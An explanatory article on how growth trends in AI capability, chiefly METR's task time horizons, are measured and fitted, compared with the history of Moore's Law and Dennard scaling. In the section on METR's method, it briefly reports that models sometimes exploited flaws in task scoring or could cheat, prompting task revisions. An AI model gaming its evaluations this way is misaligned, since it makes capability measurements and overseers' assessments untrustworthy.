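# Trend fitting for machine-learning capability growth and its comparison with Moore's Law

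## How a growth trend is measured and fitted

Trend fitting means finding a curve that runs close to a series of dated measurements and reading a growth rate from it. In machine learning, researchers and investors use it to estimate how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving. They usually compare the growth with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A New York Times article that The Indian Express carried in April 2026 made this comparison using a chart by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The chart plots the length of the tasks that models can complete, and the article discussed what it would mean if that curve kept climbing as Moore's did.

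A claim that AI capability grows as transistor counts did requires a quantity to measure, a curve that describes its growth and a reason to expect the curve to continue. Engineers can count transistors, but capability has to be estimated. The task lengths in METR's chart are statistical estimates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), and a better method can change them.

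### Types of scale

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they don't show how far apart the runners were. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same step as going from 20 to 30. A ratio scale also has a true zero, a point at which there is none of the thing being measured. Weight has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one sack twice as heavy as another.

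An exponential trend is growth by a constant factor per unit of time, and such a factor is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. Suppose a thermometer reads 1, 2, 4 and 8 degrees Celsius on four successive days. These readings double each day, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 33.8, 35.6, 39.2 and 46.4, which do not, because the doubling depends on where Celsius places its zero. The differences between successive days double on both scales. On an interval scale, such as either of these, one can therefore say that growth is speeding up, but not that the quantity itself doubled. On an ordinal scale one cannot even say that growth is speeding up, because any rescaling that keeps the values in order is equally valid.

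Minutes have a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that task length doubles every seven months. It is much less clear whether capability also doubles. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. They estimated that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their difficulty scale has no natural zero, so it cannot be used to say that one task is twice as hard as another.

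A measure can also have a zero that no model could reach. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) tracks the average error of the company's models in predicting text, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a recent model. Text is never fully predictable, so the error has a floor above zero, but nobody knows its value. The total error fell by 23%. If the floor were 0.6 (an invented figure), the avoidable part of the error would have fallen by 59%.

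### Four curves

In the formulas below, *t* is time and *y* is the quantity measured. Linear growth, y = a + bt, adds the same amount in every unit of time. Exponential growth, y = a·e^(bt), multiplies by the same factor in every unit of time, so it is a straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis. The logistic curve, or S-curve, y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), grows almost exponentially at first, reaches half its ceiling K at its inflection point, date m, and then levels off. Hyperbolic growth, y = c / (s − t), goes to infinity as t approaches the date s. It doubles whenever the time left until s halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

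An exponential and a logistic are hard to tell apart early on. The logistic equals its early exponential multiplied by (1 − y/K), where y is the logistic's current value and K is its ceiling, so at a tenth of the ceiling it is only 10% below the exponential. Measurements of AI are far less precise than that. For example, METR (2026) estimates a task length of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

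The name of a fitted curve can mislead if the data were log-transformed first. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI progress, takes the logarithm of task length before fitting any curves. Its "linear" curve therefore describes task length in minutes growing exponentially, and its "exponential" curve describes it growing as an exponential of an exponential.

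### From a straight line to a doubling time

Taking logarithms turns y = a·e^(bt) into ln y = ln a + bt, which is a straight line with slope b. Ordinary least squares fits the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. The quantity has doubled when e^(bt) = 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by b, or about 0.693/b.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind METR's chart, measures AI models by their time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a fitted curve gives a model a 50% chance of success. The paper regresses the logarithm of the time horizon on release date and finds a doubling time of 207 days, which corresponds to a slope of 0.00335 per day in the natural logarithm.

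A doubling time of *n* months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/n) per year:

| Doubling time | Factor in one year | Factor in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41 | 5.7 |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 380 |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 100,000 |

The last column shows that error bars matter a lot here, because any error in the doubling time goes into the exponent. Kwa and colleagues give a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time. Over five years, a doubling time of 240 days means growth by a factor of about 200, while 166 days means a factor of about 2,000.

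*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) calculates confidence intervals for the doubling times of a range of AI metrics by putting the confidence limits of the slope into the doubling-time formula, which accounts for the scatter of the points around the line. Kwa and colleagues instead randomly resampled their task families, tasks and test runs 10,000 times and refitted the line each time, to account for chance in the choice of tasks. Neither method accounts for future changes in the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty in their forecast of when models will manage month-long tasks to such changes and to the gap between test tasks and real ones.

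The doubling time can also be short when there has been very little progress. Suppose the log-odds of success are α + γ·(release date) − β·ln(task length). At a fixed success rate, task length then doubles every β·ln 2/γ. If long tasks are barely harder than short ones, β is close to zero and so is the doubling time, even when success rates hardly change. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of AI on labour-market tasks that workers graded, reports a doubling time of 2.7 months and gives this same warning. Its preferred measure of speed is the change in success rates, which seems sensible.

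### Choices that change the answer

The fitted trend depends heavily on whether the curve is fitted to time horizons in minutes or to their logarithms. In Kwa and colleagues' data, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a time horizon of 2 seconds and its o3 (2025) has one of 110 minutes. If a curve misses both by 10%, the two errors count equally in a logarithmic fit, but in a fit to minutes the squared error on o3 counts about eleven million times as much as the one on GPT-2, so the last few models alone determine the curve's shape.

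In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to time horizons measured in minutes and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, already in the past. The curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted its line to logarithms, so a comparison in minutes favours the logistic, and Ge and colleagues say the two are not directly comparable. Logarithms look like the better choice for this series because the uncertainty grows roughly in proportion to the estimate. METR's interval for an early version of GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes around an estimate of 3.5, roughly a factor of two either way, and the interval for Opus 4.5 is similarly wide relative to its estimate of 320 minutes.

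Analysts must also choose which models to include, and most keep only frontier models, meaning those that score higher than every model released before them. If all models are included, the fitted line partly depends on how many small, cheap ones developers happen to release. Keeping only record-setters also introduces bias, because a model with a lucky score enters the series and can exclude a slightly better successor. Several small releases in quick succession also add points to one stretch of the line and can look like faster progress. To check for such effects, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways, using record-setters, the main numbered releases of three developers, the best score available on each day, and daily values that rise evenly from one record to the next. Its broad conclusions held in all four.

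The starting date matters more than any of this, at least for METR's series. METR's January 2026 update gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for the data from 2019 on, 130.8 days from 2023 and 88.6 days from 2024. These correspond to growth of 3.6, 6.9 and 17 times a year. Growth may have sped up, but a short window also has few data points, and Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it rested on seven frontier models. An analyst who picks the starting date after looking at the chart can get nearly any of these numbers. It is safer to estimate a breakpoint, the date at which the trend changes slope, as part of the fit, and to accept it only if the better fit outweighs a penalty for the extra parameters. Epoch AI includes a curve of this kind among its candidates.

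Finally, a model can be dated in more than one way. Kwa and colleagues use the day the developer first announced it publicly. They also tried estimated training dates, among other variations, and found their results largely unchanged. A constant delay between training and release would shift the trend line sideways without changing its slope, but the slope would change if the delay grew or shrank over time.

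Unreleased models make a growth trend harder to fit. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR examined three internal Anthropic models in autumn 2026 whose training had ended between July and October. A chart that dated these models by the end of their training and older models by their release would shift the newest points to the left and exaggerate the speed-up. But if the internal models are left out, one could argue for a single jump and no lasting change of pace, the blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times and ruled out that explanation.

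### R-squared and out-of-sample tests

R-squared is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted curve accounts for. Kwa and colleagues report an R-squared of at least 0.96 for their exponential, fitted to 12 frontier models. This is less conclusive than it sounds, because in a series that rises throughout, most of the variation is the rise itself, and almost any rising curve will capture it. For example, the squares of the whole numbers from 0 to 10 do not lie on a line, but the best straight line through them has an R-squared of 0.93. Extended to 15, that line gives 135, while the true value is 225.

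The exponential fits better than the two alternatives Kwa and colleagues tried, a straight line in minutes and a hyperbola, which both fitted poorly. Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates play no part in estimating the time horizons, so the exponential pattern is a finding about the models and not a product of the method. However, a high R-squared cannot rule out an S-curve still in its early part. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR did not fit an S-curve because, with data from only the left side of the curve, tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. This is a fair reason to leave the logistic curve out of the chart, but it is not evidence that a ceiling is far away.

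An out-of-sample test checks a curve against data that the analyst did not use to fit it. Epoch AI fits each candidate curve to the earliest models, starting with at least four or five, then predicts everything that came later and records the errors at distances of up to twelve months. It then adds one observation and repeats the process. A flexible curve that follows random variation in the early data does badly in this test. But several curves did about equally well on most of Epoch AI's measures, and it could not pin down a precise growth rate. Its main measure was the error within six months, which is a much easier test than the five-year extrapolations people make from these charts.

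Kwa and colleagues ran this kind of test backwards. They fitted a line to models from 2023 on, leaving out the very short tasks they had written to measure older models, and extended it into the past. The doubling time was 172 days, within the margin of error of the estimate from the full series. Ge and colleagues had so few models that they report errors only on the data they fitted, so their logistic curve has not been tested this way. Nguyen and Fithian use held-out data to check the estimates for individual models, but not the line through them.

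### Trends and scaling laws

A trend relates performance to time, whereas a scaling law relates it to inputs, usually computing power, the amount of training data and model size. A common scaling law, which has no time variable, is L = E + A·C^(−k), where L is the prediction error, C is the computation used in training, and E is the error that no model can get below.

The trend over time and the scaling law are connected through spending. If developers increase C by a constant factor every year, the avoidable error L − E shrinks exponentially over time, at k times the growth rate of C. If they stopped increasing C, the trend would end, but the scaling law would still hold. Extending a trend line therefore also means forecasting budgets and chip supply.

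Trends can also change slope for other reasons. The Indian Express reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the change to AI's help with the research. A scaling law with fixed constants and computation as its only input would not have predicted this change. The prediction error of OpenAI's models also began to fall much faster in 2026, but OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-running research and investment in computation, and to a lesser extent to automation.

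## Transistor counts and what made Moore's Law hold

Moore's Law also began as a straight line through a few points on a logarithmic chart. In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, director of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the industry's next ten years. Integrated circuits, which put many components on one piece of silicon, were a few years old, and many customers still preferred to buy single transistors and wire their own designs. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) argued that integration would make electronics much cheaper.

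### The 1965 forecast

Moore plotted the number of components per chip that minimized the manufacturing cost per component, not the number of transistors on a typical chip. These components included transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors.

Adding components to a small circuit spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, so the cost per component falls almost in inverse proportion to their number. But a more complex circuit is also more likely to contain a defect that ruins the whole chip. Beyond some size, the share of working chips drops so fast that the cost per component rises again. The number of components that minimizes this cost increases as manufacturing improves. *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995), which looks back at the forecast, puts that number at about ten in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. Moore expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970,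 at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component.

According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore's line went through five points, dated from 1959 to 1964. The earliest point was a single transistor. Doubling that one component every year from 1959 to 1975 gives 2^16, or 65,536, which explains the forecast of 65,000 components for 1975. Mollick (2006) adds that the last point came from a product that Fairchild was still developing. Moore had even fewer points than the seven behind METR's 2024–2025 trend, and he didn't expect much precision.

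Moore's forecast for 1975 was off by only a factor of two after growth of several hundredfold. The most complex chip on sale that year was a 16,384-bit memory with about 32,000 components by his count. The number of components per chip had doubled nine times in ten years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* also reports.

### The 1975 revision

By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel and had a better method than extending a line. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into factors and asked of each one whether it could continue:

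| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | 100 | 6.6 |
| Together | 64,000 | 16 |

Cleverness meant using less of the chip's surface for wiring and for the gaps that isolate components. Moore inferred its contribution, rather than measuring it, by dividing the growth that the yearly doubling implied, about 65,000-fold, by the other two factors. If he had used the 32,000 components actually reached, the factor for cleverness would have been about 50.

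Moore saw no obstacle to larger chips or finer lines, but he expected limited further gains from clever design. The 1975 memory was a charge-coupled device (CCD), which packs its active areas side by side and leaves almost no space to save, so he allowed cleverness at most another factor of four. Without the contribution from cleverness, growth over the previous sixteen years was 640-fold, a doubling about every 21 months. Moore forecast that by the end of the decade the count would double about every two years.

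Moore's revised growth rate was about right, but the slowdown came earlier than he predicted. He knew that Intel was developing larger CCD memories and assumed they would keep component counts doubling every year for a while. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles from the packaging could erase stored bits. CCDs were especially sensitive to this, and the new memories never reached the market. Growth slowed immediately, so component counts fell below his forecast. Moore concluded in 1995 that the calculation would have been more accurate without his inside knowledge.

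This episode seems to me more impressive than the 1965 success because Moore used his breakdown to predict a change of slope and give a reason for it, which he could not have done by extending a straight line.

### A definition that moved

"Moore's Law" now refers to several different claims. In 1965 Moore tracked the level of chip complexity with the lowest cost per component. By 1975 he was plotting the most complex chips on the market. He reasoned that they could not be much more complex than the cheapest ones because costs rose so steeply with complexity. Intel's *Press Kit* describes the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The popular figure of 18 months has no clear origin, and none of the writers Mollick asked could trace it.

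Mollick's broader argument is that the law looks accurate partly because its definition changed whenever the industry did. The 1975 chart contains no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore later explained that it was hard to find products from those years that came close to the potential limit. Leaving out the other chips made sense for a chart of what factories could do, but those chips would have fallen below the line. The equivalent for METR would be to leave out every AI model that fell short of its trend. In 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, reprinted the chart in *Science* without that qualification, and readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth.

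The type of chip used to track Moore's Law also changed. Around 1980, people treated the law as a rule about DRAMs because these memory chips pack transistors more densely than processors do. Later they went back to processors, often measuring speed instead of transistor count.

Mollick tested the law on its most uniform series, the transistors per square millimetre of 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Density doubled about every 26 months, and an exponential fit explained 76% of the variation (an R-squared of 0.76). Kwa and colleagues' exponential fit for AI time horizons explains at least 96%. The DRAM trend is still much easier to defend as a dependable regularity, which is another reason not to judge a trend by its R-squared.

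### Why smaller transistors were better

Doubling the number of transistors on a chip is of little use if the chip overheats. Moore argued in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit area. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) turned this into design rules for the MOSFET, a transistor that uses the voltage on a gate to switch a current on and off.

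The rules, now known as Dennard scaling, use a single factor κ. The designer divides every length by κ, vertical ones included, divides the voltages by κ, and multiplies the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by κ. The rest follows:

- The current falls by κ, so the power of each circuit, voltage times current, falls by κ².
- The area of each circuit also falls by κ², so power per unit area stays the same.
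- The capacitance (the charge that a circuit must move per volt) falls by κ, and so does the time it takes to switch.

With a scaling factor of κ = 1.4, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, each switches 1.4 times as fast, and the chip gives off no more heat. The energy for one switching operation is power multiplied by time, so it falls by a factor of κ³, to a little over a third of its previous value. Dennard and colleagues built transistors with κ = 5, shrinking the insulating layer under the gate from 1,000 to 200 ångströms, and their measurements largely matched the predictions.

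Making transistors smaller improved speed, power consumption, reliability and cost at once, which is unusual in engineering. Moore called this an exception to Murphy's Law. He also attributed the industry's progress to demand, because new uses for cheaper electronics kept appearing. By 1995 a four-megabit DRAM, with more than four million transistors, cost less than one transistor had in 1960.

### The end of Dennard scaling

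A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current. This leakage depends exponentially on the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on. Dennard and colleagues pointed out in 1974 that the steepness of this relationship does not scale with transistor size, because it depends on temperature. Each further cut in the threshold voltage therefore multiplies the leakage.

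For decades the leakage was too small to matter. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues reviewed the problem in 2005 in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*. By then, leakage was a significant part of a chip's power budget. Designers could no longer freely lower the threshold voltage, and lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold made circuits slow. From the 130-nanometre generation on, supply voltage fell slowly or not at all.

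The energy of a switching operation is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. If voltage stays fixed, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by a factor of κ cuts this energy only by κ, rather than by the κ³ achieved when voltage falls too. Area still falls by κ², so heat per unit area rises by κ even at the same clock speed. Designers could therefore keep adding transistors, but they could no longer run all of them faster.

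The industry had never followed the scaling rules exactly. According to Horowitz and colleagues, it kept the supply at 5 volts for four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. This was possible because it switched to CMOS, a circuit design that used about a tenth of the power of its predecessor. Designers also roughly doubled clock frequencies with each generation, which was faster than the transistors themselves sped up. Power per unit area, which the rules would have kept constant, rose about thirtyfold from the mid-1980s on.

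*Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) argues that transistor counts could not have grown for so many decades without Dennard scaling, because the chips would have melted. This is plausible until the mid-2000s, but counts kept rising after Dennard scaling ended, so it was not necessary for every later doubling. Engineers saved power in other ways, including giving up faster clocks and using the extra transistors in parallel.

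### A forecast that became a target

Physics made it possible to shrink transistors but did not determine when each new generation of chips would arrive. In *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*, Bohr (2007) notes that new generations arrived about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s and about every two years after that.

Moore told Mollick that probably nobody was planning a business around his forecast in 1975, so the common explanation of the schedule, that Moore's Law was a self-fulfilling prophecy, cannot account for its first decade. Mollick gives more weight to competition from Japan. Between 1976 and 1979 the Japanese government put a quarter of a billion dollars into a joint research programme with five electronics companies. These companies then brought 64K DRAMs to market almost two years before most American firms, which had delayed their own chips to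 try out more advanced techniques. Costs fell quickly with volume, so late entrants had to match prices that early sellers had already cut. A firm could lose by moving too slowly or by attempting too large a step. By 1983 Japanese companies had three-quarters of the DRAM market.

The chip industry later began to coordinate formally. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines (which print the circuit pattern), new materials and new test equipment. Different companies make most of these, and they all have to be ready at about the same time. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) traces the American planning effort from workshops in 1987 to the industry-wide roadmap of 1992. Moore chaired the committee responsible for the roadmap. About 200 people met in Texas, in eleven working groups, and set out what each technology would have to achieve over the next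 fifteen years. They also divided up the cost of processing a wafer, allotting 35% to lithography.

The 1994 edition assumed that complexity would keep quadrupling every three years, which means doubling every 18 months. Many experts doubted this, but the planners could not agree on a specific slowdown, so they kept the old rate. By then Moore's Law was no longer an independent forecast, because the companies that had to make it come true were using it to decide what to build.

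The industry could perhaps have gone faster. A 1991 workshop drew up a plan to get about one generation ahead of schedule by 2000. Spencer and Seidel report general agreement that the technology could be accelerated, but doubts about whether doing so would pay.

Later roadmaps recorded the slowdown. HPCwire's *More Doom and Gloom on Moore's Law…Sort of* (February 2016) relayed a report in *Nature* that the next roadmap would acknowledge for the first time that the law was nearing its end. A successor roadmap, IRDS (2016), forecast that feature sizes would level off around 2024, though the new extreme ultraviolet lithography was already delaying this.

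### The rising cost of each doubling

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. It estimates that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the growth rate stayed the same, each researcher now contributes about an eighteenth as much to it.

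An 18-fold increase in the number of researchers over four to five decades is growth of roughly 6 to 7% a year, so the exponential growth in transistor counts depended on exponential growth in research staff. With a constant number of researchers, the doublings would have slowed, though probably not to an eighteenth of their pace, because the industry would have reached the hardest problems later.

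Factories also became more expensive. When Intel opened in 1968, a typical chipmaking machine cost about $12,000. Moore expected one to cost $12 million within a couple of years of 1995, while processing hardly more wafers per hour. New plants already cost more than $2 billion. The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* later cited an estimate of about $7 billion for an advanced plant, when Intel's revenue had grown only 2% in four years.

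Moore also extended the industry's revenue trend as a warning. Semiconductor sales were about 0.1% of world output in 1986. At the same growth rate, they would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025, and 100% by mid-century. Moore concluded that money would increasingly determine how fast the technology advanced.

### Count, speed, energy and price

While Dennard scaling worked, doubling the number of transistors also made chips faster and more efficient, and people called all of these improvements Moore's Law. Transistor count, speed and efficiency no longer improve together.

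Clock speed stalled first, in the mid-2000s, and has risen only slightly since. Energy efficiency is still improving, but without the large savings that came from lowering the voltage. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) gives the recent rate for AI chips.

The fall in the price of computing also slowed, though the change is harder to date. Grace (2017) found that a tenfold drop in price used to take about four years and now took about twelve, which means the doubling time for computing per dollar rose from 1.2 to 3.6 years. Grace called the data a mess, with conflicting prices and performance figures, and presented the slowdown as tentative.

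For AI chips, performance per dollar has improved faster than that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, estimates that the average performance per dollar spent on these chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. It was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a doubling time calculated from these three years of data mostly reflects one change of product.

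| Quantity | Earlier pace | Slowdown | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Doubling every year until about 1975 | About two years after 1975; faltering again by 2016 | Intel still states a doubling every two years |
| Clock speed | Roughly doubling each generation | Mid-2000s | Small gains |
| Energy efficiency | Up to κ³ per generation under Dennard's rules | Early 2000s, as voltage stopped falling | AI chips: 40% a year, doubling in 2.1 years (Rahman, 2024) |
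| Computation per dollar | Tenfold in about 4 years | Tenfold in about 12 years by 2017 | AI chips: 49% a year, doubling in 1.7 years (Epoch AI, 2026) |

The two-year doubling period Intel gives is a statement of Moore's Law, not a measurement. Epoch AI's dashboard has no series for transistor count or clock speed, which are no longer what buyers of AI hardware pay for. The speed of a whole AI chip is a better guide. Rahman measures this speed in 16-bit arithmetic operations in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* and finds growth of 36% a year. Part of this growth still comes from higher transistor counts. Other sources include better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI.

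### The name applied to AI

Moore noticed that by 1995 the term "Moore's Law" already covered almost anything in the semiconductor industry that formed a straight line on a logarithmic chart. In a later book, *Understanding Moore's Law*, he observed that people had come to use it for nearly any exponential change in technology.

Moore's Law first mattered in discussions of AI as an assumption about hardware. People who made predictions about AI often assumed that hardware would keep getting cheaper at the usual rate, so Grace checked computing prices in 2017. In that debate, "Moore's Law" referred to the price of computation, an input to AI.

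AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents* (2026) applies the term "Moore's Law" to growth in AI capability, as measured by METR's time horizon. It extrapolates the horizon's seven-month doubling to tasks of one working week in 2028 and one working month in 2029, and describes the trend as robust.

The New York Times article carried by The Indian Express describes Moore's Law as a doubling roughly every year and says it held for more than 50 years. This merges two versions of the law, because the yearly rate lasted only until about 1975. Fifty yearly doublings from the 50 components of 1965 would give a chip with 56 quadrillion components.

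As the article points out, AI companies resemble the chip makers who once worked towards the roadmap. They compete for the highest time-horizon scores and have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on computing in the hope that the curve will continue. But a chip maker could only meet its target by putting more transistors on a chip, while an AI developer can raise a test score by training for that kind of test, without an equal improvement elsewhere.

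### Six questions for a rival trend

Moore's Law does not pass every test that one might set for a dependable trend, so a rival should not have to either. These six questions allow a fair comparison:

1. Is the quantity a count with a true zero? For transistors it is.
2. Did the definition stay fixed? For Moore's Law it did not, and a rival whose definition stayed the same would be better in this respect.
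3. How many doublings did it last? The Computer History Museum notes that chips have passed a billion transistors, which is about thirty doublings from the single transistor of 1959. A short doubling time lets a trend reach that number sooner, but it then has fewer years in which to meet recessions, changes of technology and other shocks.
4. Did it predict later data? Moore published both forecasts before the results were in.
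5. Is the mechanism known? Dennard's rules told engineers what the next shrink would deliver and which property would eventually cause trouble. A known mechanism can warn of a slowdown before it shows up in the data.
6. What inputs kept it going? For chips these were researchers, factories and a growing market to pay for them.

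## How long a task AI models can complete

METR's time horizon is the series that people most often compare with Moore's Law. METR works out each model's horizon from about a thousand test runs and the time human experts need for the same tasks. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR has about 30 people and gets free computing credits, but no money, from the major AI companies.

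### From a set of tasks to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software problems that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven were machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, which were single steps from a developer's work lasting 1 to 30 seconds, to measure models from before 2023.

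One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip.

METR then pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, so a single slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. They had no human times for 21 tasks and relied on researchers' estimates instead.

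Next, the model attempts every task several times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. Kwa and colleagues made eight runs per task, and METR now makes six. Every run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, the pass mark is roughly what a human achieved. METR's staff also look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring, and change the score where necessary. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

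METR then fits a logistic curve to the results of each model:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability of success is 50%. This S-shaped curve describes how one model's success depends on task length and is unrelated to whether progress over time follows an S-curve.

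Suppose a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and a third of 4-hour tasks (these numbers are invented). Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 2 on the long ones, and the natural logarithms of these odds are 1.39 and −0.69. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, so each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 2.08/4 = 0.52. The log-odds reach zero, which means even odds, after 1.39/0.52 = 2.67 doublings. The model's horizon is therefore 15 × 2^2.67, or about 95 minutes, and β is 0.52/ln 2 = 0.75.

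METR fits the curve to all tasks at once and gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. The formula assumes that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. Nguyen and Fithian allowed a curved relationship, and their horizons predicted held-out results better.

The last step is the regression of log horizons on release dates, which gives the doubling time.

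The horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Several short tasks also do not add up to a long one. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work.

### The seven-month doubling and its revision

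METR's first result, published in March 2025, was that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about an hour. Kwa and colleagues trusted this growth rate more than any single horizon. If a suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the whole trend line without changing its slope.

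In January 2026 METR changed its task suite, and the slope of the fitted trend also changed. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could cheat. It also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source evaluation system from the UK AI Security Institute.

| | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
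| Of these, timed on humans | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the earlier estimates and raising the later ones made the trend line steeper. For models since 2023, estimated growth rose from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. The two fits used mostly the same models, so nearly all of the difference came from changes in how METR measured them.

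METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The new doubling time lies within the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR explains that this is weak reassurance. The interval covers what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks, so their doubling times should agree more closely.

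The testing software made a smaller difference. On the original tasks, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes on METR's old system to 6.0 on Inspect, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. The drop in average success was statistically significant for GPT-4o and o3.

METR made another change on 3 March 2026, correcting a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following chance patterns in the data. The correction lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, from 14.5 hours to about 12. An error of this kind would plausibly matter most for the newest models. A penalty on the slope flattens the curve, and if a model already succeeds at most of the tasks in the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

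### When the tasks ran out

Even the corrected estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was very imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the estimate literally.

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model succeeds half of the time to estimate that length. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of where its success rate would drop. The interval around its estimate therefore extends much further upwards than downwards, from a little less than half the estimate to 5.5 times the estimate.

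The data could provide little information about the top of the range, as a rough calculation shows. With β = 0.6, a realistic value for recent models, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 56% of eight-hour tasks and a model with a 24-hour horizon would complete 66%. A success rate based on 31 tasks has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the effect of doubling the horizon is hardly larger than the noise in the long tasks, even before allowing for errors in their estimated lengths.

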